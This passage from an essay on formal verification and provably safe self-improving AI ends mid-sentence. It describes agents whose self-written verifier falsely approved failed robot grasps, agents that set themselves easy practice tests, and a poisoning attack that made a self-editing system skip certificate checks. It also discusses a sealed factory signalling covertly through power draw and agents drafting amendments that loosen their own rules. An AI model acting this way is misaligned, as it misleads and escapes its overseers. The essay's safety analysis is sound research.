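The SEAR experiments came closer to real self-modification, since their agents saved programs and notes that later sessions inherited. In one set of simulated runs, the agents had to judge for themselves whether the robot had succeeded. One agent wrote a verifier in its first session to check whether an object had ended up in the right place. It tuned the verifier on 16 attempts, three of which were failures. The object hadn't moved in any of the three, so the agent had no example of an object that moved but landed in the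 wrong place.

The verifier approved 699 later attempts, and 91% of those approvals were wrong. The robot stopped trying whenever the verifier reported success, so it ended 637 failed attempts without another grasp. The agent saved the verifier's conclusion as a fact, and every later session relied on it. This run succeeded on 4.6% of its tests, while two other runs with the same setup but without that verifier succeeded on 15.5% and 23.6%. This was only one run of three, and Wang and colleagues warn that runs often differ a lot by luck, but the cause of the wrong verdicts is clear enough.

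Each version of the compiler passed its correctness on to the next because somebody had proved that it would. Here, nothing checked the mistake again, so it carried over from each session to the next. A single outside test with a misplaced object would probably have exposed it.

Using a better learned judge wouldn't be enough. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai et al., 2026) describes a test of 13 AI models that judged from images whether a robot had succeeded. The best scored 0.77 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of such judges, points out that the same judge may select the training data, rank the candidates, supply the rewards and decide which actions to allow, in which case a single error affects all four and looks like a correct result each time.

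A related problem occurred with real robots when agents set their own tests. In six practice runs, the agents stopped practising after ten successes in a row. Only one of the resulting programs then succeeded in all ten scenes that a human operator had set up, and two succeeded in just four. During practice, the agents had reset the scenes themselves and rarely created the difficult ones.

These systems could not change their own improvement procedure. *Hyperagents* (2026) removes that restriction from the Darwin Gödel Machine by including the procedure in the code that the agent can edit. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an attack on this system. Researchers gave it some tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which programs normally reject. In response, the improvement procedure added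 a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, and they kept doing so after further rounds on clean tasks.

A proof checker could have rejected any program that skipped the check, but only if someone had thought to put that rule in the specification. Further testing didn't remove the instruction, presumably because insecure code can still pass a test of whether it works. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends making security checks part of selection, so that a version with an unsafe shortcut never becomes a parent. When a system can edit its improvement procedure, those checks have to be somewhere it can't edit. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems with editable improvement procedures mostly measure gains in ability and pay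 less attention to whether safety rules survive or whether people can still intervene.

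## An autonomous factory closed off from people

A self-improving AI that ran a mine, a power station or a factory would handle matter as well as information, so a proof about it would have to include some physics. Chlipala's example is a factory with no people inside. Its walls protect the AI from the outside world, unlike the older idea of keeping a dangerous AI in a box to protect everyone else. The outside world is so messy that designers often have to rely on neural networks that nobody can verify.

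His recipe has three steps:

1. Find a part of the economy in which machines can make all the decisions.
2. Design that region together with the AI agents that will run it, so that the agents can understand it as cheaply as possible.
3. Specify the region's interface with the rest of the world, which is a promise about the service it provides.

The factory is a walled block of space that is required to produce particular goods. The AI inside doesn't have to understand ordinary language or work safely beside people on an assembly line. It may not need vision either, because everything can move along fixed paths with easily detected markers. The control software can be written in languages that no human understands, and the factory can keep redesigning itself as long as every version provably meets the same requirement.

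Several factories could also combine into a "mega-factory" that invents new components and builds new factories to make them, all behind one interface. The contracts between these factories would be intermediate specifications that nobody outside would have to trust. Chlipala adds that a finished product can be easier to specify than its components, so the mega-factory's specification might be shorter than those of its parts.

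### A first draft of the promise

Chlipala expects the promise to be hard to write, because it has to describe the goods in physical terms and also rule out harm such as toxic emissions seeping through the walls. He doesn't write one out. For a factory that makes steel bolts, a first draft might look like this:

| Clause | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | $\forall b:\ 7.95\le d(b)\le 8.05\ \wedge\ \sigma(b)\ge 800$ | Every bolt that leaves is about 8 mm thick and withstands a stress of 800 megapascals |
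| Delivery | $\forall o:\ \text{shipped}(o)-\text{placed}(o)\le 30$ | Every order leaves within 30 days |
| Emissions | $\forall s\in\text{List},\ \forall h:\ E_s(h)\le L_s$ | No listed substance exceeds its limit in any hour |
| Energy | $\forall t:\ P(t)\le 5$ | The factory never draws more than 5 megawatts |
| Boundaries | $\forall x\in\text{Plant},\ \forall t:\ \text{pos}(x,t)\in F$ | Every part of the plant stays inside the block *F* |

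An idle factory would satisfy the guarantee if the delivery clause were left out. Proving that clause requires assuming that suppliers send enough steel and electricity.

Some clauses take more physics to prove than others. A gauge at the exit can measure every bolt's diameter, so that part of the proof needs little more than a model of the gauge. Strength is harder to prove because measuring it usually destroys the bolt. The factory can test a sample, which gives only a probability, or rely on a model of how the steel's composition and heat treatment affect its strength.

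The proof can use a simple law to limit some emissions. Chemical reactions don't create atoms, so a factory that has taken in 10 kg of lead can't release more than 10 kg, however often it redesigns itself. The proof only has to cover how much lead comes in. Dioxins, a family of toxic compounds, are much harder to limit because they consist of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and chlorine, which are all common in air, fuel and scrap. The proof has to predict which reactions will happen in the furnace.

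A circuit breaker can enforce the energy clause, and engineers understand circuit breakers well. But the clause limits only how fast the factory draws energy. If the factory stored everything it drew for 30 days, it would hold 3,600 megawatt-hours, about the energy in three kilotons of TNT.

The boundary clause needs mostly geometry, once somebody has decided what counts as part of the plant. Heat and radio signals probably wouldn't count. Even if a wall blocked radio, the factory could send messages by varying how much electricity it drew.

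The draft also doesn't mention fire, noise or water use. It would allow the factory to make bolts from radioactive scrap and to release a whole hour's allowance of a toxic gas in one second. It doesn't account for a firefighter or burglar who enters a building designed on the assumption that nobody is there. It also gives people no way to switch the factory off, and the delivery clause is a reason not to add one, since a factory that stops will miss its deadlines.

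The most dangerous gap may be in the list of substances. An optimiser set to cut costs could replace a listed solvent with an equally toxic one that isn't on the list, much as an optimiser could have deleted IronFleet's handling of repeated requests. If the clause instead listed the permitted emissions and forbade everything else, nobody would have to predict which new chemicals might be harmful. But every real factory releases traces of many substances, so the clause would have to permit tiny amounts of anything, and some poisons are dangerous in tiny amounts.

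### When the factory builds more factories

Chlipala expects the basic safety rules to stay largely the same from one factory to the next. That works for a rule such as "no part of the plant leaves the block", but not for a limit on each factory's emissions. If the number of factories doubled every year, starting from one, there would be 1,024 after ten years. Together they could release 1,024 times as much as the first while each obeyed its limit.

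One solution is to make each factory share its own allowance with any factory it builds:

$$L_{\text{parent, after}}+L_{\text{child}}\ \le\ L_{\text{parent, before}}$$

By induction, the total never exceeds the first factory's allowance, however many factories there are. The same rule would work for energy, land and any other quantity that adds up. It wouldn't cover emissions that are harmless separately but react with each other, or a design fault that made every factory fail on the same day.

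### Why engineers can ignore voltages

The proof of the lightbulb controller also rests on physical assumptions, but they cause very little trouble. Chlipala has never taken a class in electrical engineering and says he couldn't explain how flows of electrons make a circuit work. He can still design hardware because the digital abstraction lets engineers treat a wire as carrying a zero or a one.

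A real wire can carry any voltage within some range. Engineers design components so that the voltages cluster near the two ends of the range, and then treat the low ones as zero and the high ones as one. Suppose every logic gate reads anything below 0.3 volts as zero and anything above 0.7 as one, but always outputs less than 0.1 or more than 0.9. A signal can then pick up 0.2 volts of interference on its way to the next gate, which will still read it correctly and send out a clean signal. Because each gate removes small errors, they don't build up over millions of gates.

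The abstraction sometimes fails, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit or, in Chlipala's example, a saboteur heats the processor with a hair dryer. Engineers can usually ignore such failures, partly because the semiconductor industry has spent decades making them rare.

They happen more often when somebody tries to cause them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that attackers have hacked some formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In RowHammer, the best-known attack of this kind, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The program performs only operations that the machine's specification allows, but the flipped bits mean that the hardware no longer behaves as specified.

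### Chemistry, machines and attackers

Machinery can have something like the digital abstraction. A pallet on a rail with numbered stops is either at stop 7 or it isn't, and a notch in the rail can pull a slightly misplaced pallet into position, just as a gate corrects a slightly wrong voltage. Chlipala's fixed paths and markers serve the same purpose. Rails wear out, though, so the proof would have to assume that the factory detects wear before it causes errors.

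In chemistry, purification can remove some of the variation between batches. A distillation column can take in a mixture of varying quality and produce something within a narrow range. A plant that purified and tested the product of every step could treat each batch as simply "acceptable" or "unacceptable", but this would take time and energy, and would only catch the impurities that somebody had thought to test for. Showing that a substance is safe for people is harder still. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to show that a molecule is non-toxic, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

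The factory's ability to redesign itself makes this worse. The lightbulb controller's software can change while the assumptions about its circuits stay the same, but if the factory invents a new alloy or type of furnace, the old model may not describe it. People could require every version of the factory to use only materials and machines from a catalogue, each with a well-tested model. The factory could then rearrange them freely, but somebody would have to run experiments before adding anything new to the catalogue. Many of the improvements people would want from such a factory probably need materials or machines outside any catalogue they could write today.

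No equivalent of the digital abstraction exists for attackers, because an attacker looks for cases where an assumption fails. Chlipala accepts that it seems impossible to block sabotage entirely. He writes that an attack could force the AI agents to deal directly with the laws of physics, and that less transparent methods such as deep learning would then become dominant again. The factory would therefore depend most on unverified software when it was under attack.

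People can also be wrong about whether a region is closed. In September 2026, Anthropic described tests in which its AI models broke into outside systems because an environment meant to be isolated had internet access.

### How a world model can allow for its own errors

Guaranteed Safe AI, a programme that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, is meant to address some of these problems. Its definition requires the world model to cover every future effect of the AI that is relevant to the specification and, where possible, to overestimate what could go wrong.

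*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands. At level 3, it is a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited. At level 4, somebody has proved that the model follows from the laws of physics. Level 5 requires no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. One system can mix levels. The bolt factory's limit on lead might reach level 4, while its model of furnace chemistry would probably reach level 3 at best.

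The factory's designers can't know when a lorry driver will arrive or how well the driver will park, but they can list a wide range of possibilities and prove that the factory is safe in all of them. The model can then stay simple because it doesn't have to predict everything, but the factory will be more cautious than it usually needs to be.

The model can also include an estimate of its own reliability. If it is wrong with probability at most ε in each of *n* steps, and the factory provably meets the specification according to the model, then the chance that it does so in reality is at least

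$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the chance of an error is one in a million per hour, the formula gives about a 92% chance of no errors over ten years, or 87,600 hours. For a hundred factories with independent errors, that chance falls to about 0.02%. Most modelling errors wouldn't lead to disaster, so the real odds of avoiding one would be better, but the proof wouldn't show how much better. It is also unclear how to establish the one-in-a-million figure for a factory that keeps changing.

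For self-driving cars, the paper recommends monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that takes over if they don't. A factory could have these too. The backup for a bolt factory might only have to stop the machines, but a chemical plant can't always stop safely at once, so its backup would need a reliable model of the reactions already under way.

The paper argues that the world isn't too complex to model, because an AI that could threaten humanity would itself need sufficiently accurate models to carry out complicated plans reliably. This isn't very convincing, since a plan only has to work in one way, while a guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong. For example, a poisoner doesn't need a model of the body that could show a new chemical to be harmless. The paper is more convincing when it points out that every approach to AI safety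 makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a more ambitious plan in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that proof is the only way to guarantee safe control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any task. In their plan, hardware would not run dangerous requests without a proof of safety. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, for example, the DNA synthesis machine would not make it and drones would not spread it. The AI supplying the proofs could be completely inscrutable. Tegmark also hopes to replace some neural networks with verified programs. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which an automated tool turned what a network had learned about addition into Python code, which the researchers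 then proved correct for all numbers.

Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, and that no physical system has a guarantee of this kind. Engineers used formal verification on part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. It ruled out certain design errors but didn't cover short circuits or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

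Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, somebody would have to measure the body's starting state, and scientists had so far mapped only about a millionth of one human brain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Hatfield-Dodds likens what such proofs would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

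One commenter called this a straw man, because advocates of provable safety had also proposed much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That mostly requires comparing the requested sequence with a list, not modeling the human body. The objection is fair, but a list doesn't cover a pathogen that an AI has newly invented, and Tegmark and Omohundro wanted protection from those too. The bolt factory's list of toxic substances has the same weakness.

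Omohundro's main reply was that people don't have to verify the systems they have now, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He also denied that a proof requires a full simulation. His example was a weight on a spring, which obeys $m\ddot{x}=-kx$. Its total energy *E* never changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\tfrac12 m\dot{x}^2+\tfrac12 kx^2\right)=\dot{x}\,(m\ddot{x}+kx)=0$$

The weight can therefore never be further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from the centre, and proving this doesn't require calculating its path. The argument about lead works similarly. Another commenter doubted that complex neural networks have such neat simplifications. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still keep it within proved limits.

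They also disagreed about physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Omohundro thought this unlikely to matter soon, since known physics appears to describe everything in ordinary human experience. A critic replied that engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental physics. They use different approximations for fluids, friction and semiconductors, and rely heavily on experiments. The critic's point seems more important for the factory, since a proof about the furnace is far more likely to fail because of a poor model of steel than because of the discovery of a new particle.

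Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026, and he was right. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help much with models and specifications. Progress in mathematics doesn't settle that disagreement, because proving theorems doesn't establish what a furnace contains.

Dickson also asks how someone who buys a DNA synthesis machine with a flawless proof can know that it is the machine the proof describes. This problem is especially awkward for Chlipala's factory. People can compare a program bit by bit with the one in a theorem, but nobody can compare a whole factory with its model that closely. If the factory builds its own successors, a single misplaced pipe could make the proof irrelevant. Human inspectors could look for such mistakes only if the designers kept the inside of the factory understandable and safe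 for people, which Chlipala hoped to avoid.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA aimed to provide quantitative guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation, and to test the approach on physical systems such as energy networks.

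AI then advanced faster than the programme's designers had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple describes cancelling an £18 million award for machine learning research shortly before applications closed, because ordinary AI models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA redirected the money to tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped its second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where the need was more urgent according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan from May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The change means that ARIA has tested the idea much less than it intended, not that it tried to model physical systems and failed.

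The results so far are mostly preparatory. One team working on drug supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is still working with companies to build and test the systems themselves. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many theoretical projects, some finished, meant to produce a common language for world models, specifications and proofs.

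The cybersecurity work has a more demanding test. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, asks teams to spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, after which an independent team spends a week trying to break it. An earlier American programme gives some reason for optimism, because its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board. ARIA planned to start the first projects in September 2026, but in early December it still said on its website that it would announce the successful teams in the coming months.

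Even this work leaves out much of the physical and human world. The call excludes attacks that rely on misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers, physical side channels or deceiving people. It estimates that attacks through code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even flawless proofs would not prevent most of the losses. Ammann hopes to move on to power, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

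## A specification for an economy of AI agents

Unlike a factory, which has one owner and a list of goods to deliver, an economy has many owners whose wishes conflict. It also supplies things like advice, loans and medical care, which are much harder to define than bolts. ARIA (2026) imagines AI agents that represent people, hold private information, and negotiate with other agents, institutions and humans. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys open questions about such markets, including what new institutions they might need.

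Chlipala's version resembles a special economic zone that only AI agents may enter. *Abstraction boundaries and bubbles of legibility* describes agents that compete and cooperate under shared rules, such as which agent controls which computers. People send requests into the zone and get goods and services back, while the agents keep improving themselves. The top-level specification is a guarantee about everything the zone does to the people outside it.

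### Why specifications might get easier

Chlipala expects the first simplification to come from user interfaces. A pilot can't keep track of every sensor and control in an aircraft, so designers have to decide what the cockpit shows at each moment, and a good display is hard to specify formally. An AI agent could work from a complete list of the aircraft's parts and functions. Services used by programs also don't have to keep up with fashions in screen design. If those programs have published source code, engineers can prove that the service works well for them, which nobody can do for human users.

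Chlipala expects a larger saving from the requirements themselves. Software engineers have long found that the slowest part of a project is working out what the users want. In *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy*, he argues that requirements are easier to get from programs than from people. A program must have an exact meaning for a computer to run it, whereas evolution put little pressure on human minds to be easy to understand. A program that needs another program can also copy parts of its own specification into the request, while few people have written down their life goals in a machine-readable form.

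His example is a function that raises a number *x* to the power *n*:

$$\text{power}(x,n)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n=0\\ \text{power}(x,n/2)^2 & \text{if } n \text{ is even}\\ x\cdot\text{power}(x,n-1) & \text{if } n \text{ is odd}\end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent notices that half of its calls to this function have *n* = 13. It can work through the function once with *n* fixed at 13 and keep only the multiplications:

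$$x^2=x\cdot x,\quad x^3=x\cdot x^2,\quad x^6=x^3\cdot x^3,\quad x^{12}=x^6\cdot x^6,\quad x^{13}=x\cdot x^{12}$$

The general function calls itself six times and tests the exponent 13 times to get this answer. The new one, power13, needs five multiplications and no tests. Its specification comes from replacing *n* with 13 in the old one:

$$\forall x,\ \forall n\ge 0:\ \text{power}(x,n)=x^n\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\forall x:\ \text{power13}(x)=x^{13}$$

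Chlipala thinks that eventually, in most software projects, an agent will start with a broad mission, learn which parts of its code matter in its situation, and order a program specialised for them.

Many orders would be less mechanical. An agent that has to keep a town's shops stocked can't derive the requirements for a delivery scheduler by substituting a number. It has to divide its goal ψ into smaller goals, and somebody has to prove that they are enough:

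$$\psi_1\wedge\psi_2\wedge\dots\wedge\psi_k\ \Rightarrow\ \psi$$

If the agent doesn't account for milk needing refrigeration, this proof would fail as long as ψ requires the milk to arrive fresh. If ψ doesn't mention freshness, the proof could succeed even if the milk arrives sour.

### Where the savings fall

Chlipala acknowledges that people would still have to write a specification for the whole ecosystem, a challenge that he says "remains at least as hard as usual". He also accepts that nobody will ever capture every aspect of life in formal requirements. But he claims that most programs will be deep inside the zone, where they deal only with other programs. If an economy ran on a million programs and a thousand of them dealt with people, the other 99.9% would be easier to specify. Those thousand programs, and the ecosystem as a whole, would be as hard to specify as before.

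The specifications that get easier are also the ones that an end-to-end proof already removes from the trusted base. Chlipala's argument is therefore mainly about saving effort. Saving effort matters because nobody will build a verified economy if every inner program needs months of meetings, but it doesn't reduce what people have to get right. The computer scientist Panchekha makes a compatible point about ordinary software, that verification can help with a program's inner specifications even if nobody can formalise its highest goal, such as attractiveness.

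Copying also spreads omissions. If the specification for the town's supply agent doesn't mention freshness, none of the programs derived from it has to account for freshness either, and comparing them with one another won't reveal the problem.

Readers of Chlipala's essays raised practical doubts. One, who had worked on very large corporate projects, described databases of thousands of requirements that contradicted one another despite thorough reviews. Chlipala replied that agents could supply formal requirements from the start, and that tools could check these for consistency. Another reader thought he had neglected the work of maintaining a closed zone, since standards need constant upkeep and the world around them keeps getting more complicated. Chlipala asked in reply whether the AIs themselves would find the world increasingly surprising.

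Chlipala's argument also works less well for neural networks than for some other kinds of software. A neural network defines an exact calculation, but nobody can read its goals off its weights, so they can't be passed on as a specification. He acknowledges this problem, which affects today's most capable agents.

### A short promise and its gaps

A first attempt at the top-level specification might be that no transaction *t* harms any person *p* who hasn't agreed to it:

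$$\forall t,\ \forall p:\quad \text{Harm}(t,p)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{Consent}(p,t)$$

The specification is one line long, and most people would probably approve of it. It can go wrong in at least five ways, and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

The formula may leave out something important. It considers transactions one at a time, so a thousand agents could each meet the specification by buying a few houses without noticeably harming anybody, and together make a town unaffordable. A specification can also easily omit running time, which matters even for power13. Some cryptographic systems raise numbers to a secret power. If an agent answers faster whenever the power is 13, anyone who times its answers can tell when the secret is 13, even though power13 still meets its specification.

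"Harm" and "consent" have no formal definitions. If harm means losing money, the formula permits an agent to ruin somebody's reputation. People would consent to contracts they haven't read if consent meant pressing a button marked "agree". In an economy of agents, a person's own agent would usually press the button, so the definition would also have to cover when that counts as the person's consent. Even "one agent" is hard to define. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often already a group of instances running on several models.

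People also disagree. Suppose the zone can deliver goods by day, by night or not at all. Ana prefers them in that order. Ben prefers night, then none, then day, while Cara prefers none, then day, then night. Two of the three prefer day to night, two prefer night to none, and two prefer none to day. If the specification forbids any option when a majority prefers another, it forbids all three. A proof assistant can prove that no option satisfies this rule, but it can't determine which rule the three should adopt instead. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) lists disagreement as a basic limit on specifications and adds that people may not even know which specification they prefer.

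People's wishes also change, so a specification based on what they wanted when they signed it may hold them to choices they have since abandoned. If the specification instead follows their current wishes, the agents have a reason to influence those wishes. For example, an agent that has to keep a customer satisfied with dinner might find it easier to persuade the customer to like porridge than to cook anything better.

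Finally, a strong optimiser makes every gap in a specification more dangerous. Suppose that one in a million of the permitted plans would be disastrous. A system that picked a permitted plan at random would almost never choose a disaster, but one that compared ten million plans would come across about ten. If those plans also ranked best, because the ranking left out a harm that nobody had listed, the system would choose one of them. Chlipala recommends writing specifications as if a bitter competitor would implement them and read every clause as uncharitably as possible. This is good advice, but it protects only against the readings the writer can think of, and a superintelligent competitor would think of more.

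Self-improvement makes the last problem worse. Each successor can compare more plans than its predecessor, so a specification that was safe enough for the first version may be unsafe for the hundredth, even if the specification is unchanged and every proof is valid.

### Would a list of prohibitions be enough?

People could give up on describing a good economy and forbid a few specific things. Pesce (2026), in *Defending the Loop*, uses the example of an investment mandate, a page of rules that a fund's managers must follow. Two typical rules are that no holding may exceed 5% of the fund and that the fund may not borrow more than its own capital:

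$$\forall t,\ \forall i:\ w_i(t)\le 0.05\qquad\text{and}\qquad\forall t:\ \text{debt}(t)\le\text{capital}(t)$$

Here *w*ᵢ(*t*) is the share of the fund in holding *i* at time *t*. Neither rule refers to harm or consent, and people who disagree about which investments are good can still agree on both rules. The rules can also prevent disasters. In 2012 a software update at the trading firm Knight Capital activated old code, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes on positions it never meant to take. A formally verified position limit would probably have kept the loss much smaller. Pesce argues that managers, human or artificial, could safely trade as aggressively as they liked if they provably couldn't break the mandate.

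"Safely" here means only that they would stay within the rules. Twenty holdings of 5% each satisfy the first rule even if all twenty are shipping companies and shipping collapses. Pesce accepts that a fund can follow its mandate and still be wrong about the world.

In an economy of agents, prohibitions also have to cover what agents do together. Suppose no agent may own more than 5% of any company. An agent could make ten copies of itself, and the eleven could each buy 5% of a company and together control it with 55% of the shares. To prevent this, the rule would have to define when several agents count as one, and prohibitions were supposed to avoid hard definitions like this.

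Narrow prohibitions therefore deal well with undefined terms and fairly well with disagreement, but they don't help much with unlisted dimensions or strong optimisers. If the rules forbid the easiest harmful plan, an optimiser moves on to the easiest one they allow. A set of agents that did nothing would also obey every prohibition. If people also require the economy to feed them or treat their illnesses, they have to describe good service again.

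Even so, a short list of proved prohibitions could be very valuable, because a theorem that rules out only a little can still block a complete takeover, as in the earlier argument about code injection. Prohibitions on specific catastrophes may be the most realistic top-level specification for now, but they don't guarantee that the economy will serve people well.

### Is a detailed enough specification just the program?

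Some programmers doubt that specifications save any work. Gabriella Gonzalez argues in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that a document precise enough to produce a working program reliably must become code or something very like it. Gonzalez examined Symphony, an OpenAI program for coordinating coding agents. OpenAI published it with a specification that it said an AI could use to rebuild the program in any language. The specification is a sixth as long as the program and includes lists of database fields, formulas for how long to wait before retrying, and pseudocode. When Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony in Haskell from the specification, the result had several bugs and made no progress on creating an empty repository.

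Symphony's specification is in English, and nobody proved anything about the result, so the failure isn't evidence against formal proof. But the argument about length also applies to formal specifications.

The usual reply is that a short specification can govern a long program. The whole-number square root of *n*, for example, is the number *r* for which

$$r^2\le n<(r+1)^2$$

The formula doesn't show how to find *r*. *CLEVER* (2025), a set of test problems for AI, favors specifications of this kind over ones that calculate the answer, because those reveal the program. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) compared three possible predictors of how hard it is for AI to write a program with a proof, and specification length was the weakest. It gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state but needs a very long proof.

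Both sides are right, but about different programs. Suppose a specification ψ covers only inputs and outputs, and at least one program provably meets it. Then a very simple program can do the job. It goes through all possible programs and proofs, stops at the first program with a valid proof that it meets ψ, and runs that program. The simple program consists of ψ plus a search routine and a proof checker, which have some fixed length *c*. Therefore

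$$\text{length of the shortest program that meets }\psi\ \le\ \text{length}(\psi)+c$$

This program would be far too slow to use. Practical programs for sorting or square roots can be much longer than their specifications because the extra code makes them fast. The inequality also limits how short a specification can be. If every program that would satisfy people is at least a million lines long, no specification that guarantees satisfaction can be much shorter. This happens when a program must record many separate decisions, such as the rules of a tax system or the fields in Symphony's database.

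A specification of what people want from an economy would contain a great many such decisions. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* reports a conjecture that many tasks would need more than a million lines of formal specification. For comparison, it notes that the EU's AI Act is 144 pages long and not remotely formal, and that critics still call it very incomplete. It also gives web standards as an example of how long specifications get. Chlipala uses web standards to show that programmers often inherit ready-made requirements, and they support both points.

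The top-level specification can be kept short by referring to people instead of describing them. "Deliver what the customer orders, within these limits" fits on one line because the customers supply the details later. Chlipala's zone works like this. But each order is then a small specification of its own, and somebody has to check that it matches what the customer meant.

### Checking a specification against what people meant

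*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) considers the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one customer might expect 1, 2, 3, 4, and another might expect 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. Only the customer can say which is right. Experts can also miss gaps in a specification. Reviewers labelled a formal specification for finding the common elements of two lists as "strong", although a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. An automated test found the gap by changing correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

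AI can help by asking good questions. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a small study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to check specifications without asking a person. They had two small AI models turn programming tasks into logic. When the models did this directly, 21% to 49% of the specifications were right on an easier set of tasks and 9% to 32% on a harder set, depending on the model and its settings. Taking the most common answer helped, but a model often repeats the same mistake. In one task, a wrong specification appeared eight times in 30 attempts and the right one five times.

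The team therefore built two artificial languages for each task, designed so that the same specification would have a different structure in each. The model wrote the specification in both, and the method accepted it only if a solver proved that the two versions meant the same thing. Between 50% and 81% of the accepted specifications were right, but the method accepted a specification for only about 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones. Larger models would probably do better.

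One disagreement between the two languages was more useful than agreement would have been, because it revealed a gap in the task description. The task was to decide whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word. When the second word was empty, most of the specifications in one language required the answer "no", while all ten in the other required "yes". The description didn't cover that case, so the user would have to decide which answer was correct.

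Other proposals work in a similar way. *Djinnlang* (2026) responds to the complaint that specifications only move errors elsewhere. It advises programmers to state what they want in as many ways as possible, so that a verifier can find contradictions. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), which describes generating a coding agent from a 926-word specification, suggests giving the specification to two engineers or two AI models and comparing the results. These methods find ambiguities and contradictions, but they can miss a requirement that nobody stated.

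They also rely on questions that people can answer. A developer can decide in seconds whether the common elements of two short lists should include a repeated 2. To test a specification for an economy, people would have to judge examples of how societies might develop over decades, and many wouldn't know whether they liked the result until they lived in it.

### Who may change the specification

The first specification will contain mistakes, so people will want to correct it. If nobody can change it, those mistakes will be permanent, including assumptions that were right when somebody made them. Pesce's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and broke apart 37 seconds after ignition on its first flight in 1996. Its navigation software had failed while converting a number that was too large to fit into 16 bits. Engineers had deliberately left the conversion unprotected because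 the number could never get that large on the gentler flight path of the previous rocket, Ariane 4. A valid proof based on Ariane 4's flight path wouldn't have saved the rocket.

Pesce recommends that a specification state the range of conditions it covers, and that the system stop safely and report if conditions leave that range. The system may then draft an amendment, but only people may approve it. He compares the system to a thermostat, which can adapt to winter but can't decide that the family prefers the cold. The comparison is helpful, but an economy that supplies hospitals with medicine can't simply stop while people consider an amendment.

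If people can amend the specification, the inductive proof shows that every version of the system satisfies whichever specification is in force, and that the specification changes only according to an amendment rule *R*. It no longer shows that every version satisfies ψ. The guarantee therefore depends on *R*. If *R* accepts any amendment signed with a certain private key, anyone who steals the key can rewrite the economy's goals without invalidating any proof.

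*R* has the same problem as the specification. If nobody can change *R*, its mistakes are permanent, and it might require approval from an office that no longer exists. If people can change *R* by following *R* itself, a single bad amendment can remove the protection against later bad ones.

If the agents are scored on meeting the specification, they also have a reason to draft amendments that loosen it and to persuade people to approve them. They could also draft more amendments than people can read. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* suggests that a specification should take no more than 15 minutes to read. At that rate, someone who did nothing else could read 32 in an eight-hour day, while the agents could draft thousands. People would soon need AI summaries, perhaps from the same agents that wanted the changes. A rule against manipulating the voters would help, but "manipulation" also lacks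 a formal definition.

It would reduce the load if only people could loosen the rules, while the agents could tighten them on their own. A proof checker can enforce this by accepting a new specification ψ′ automatically only if
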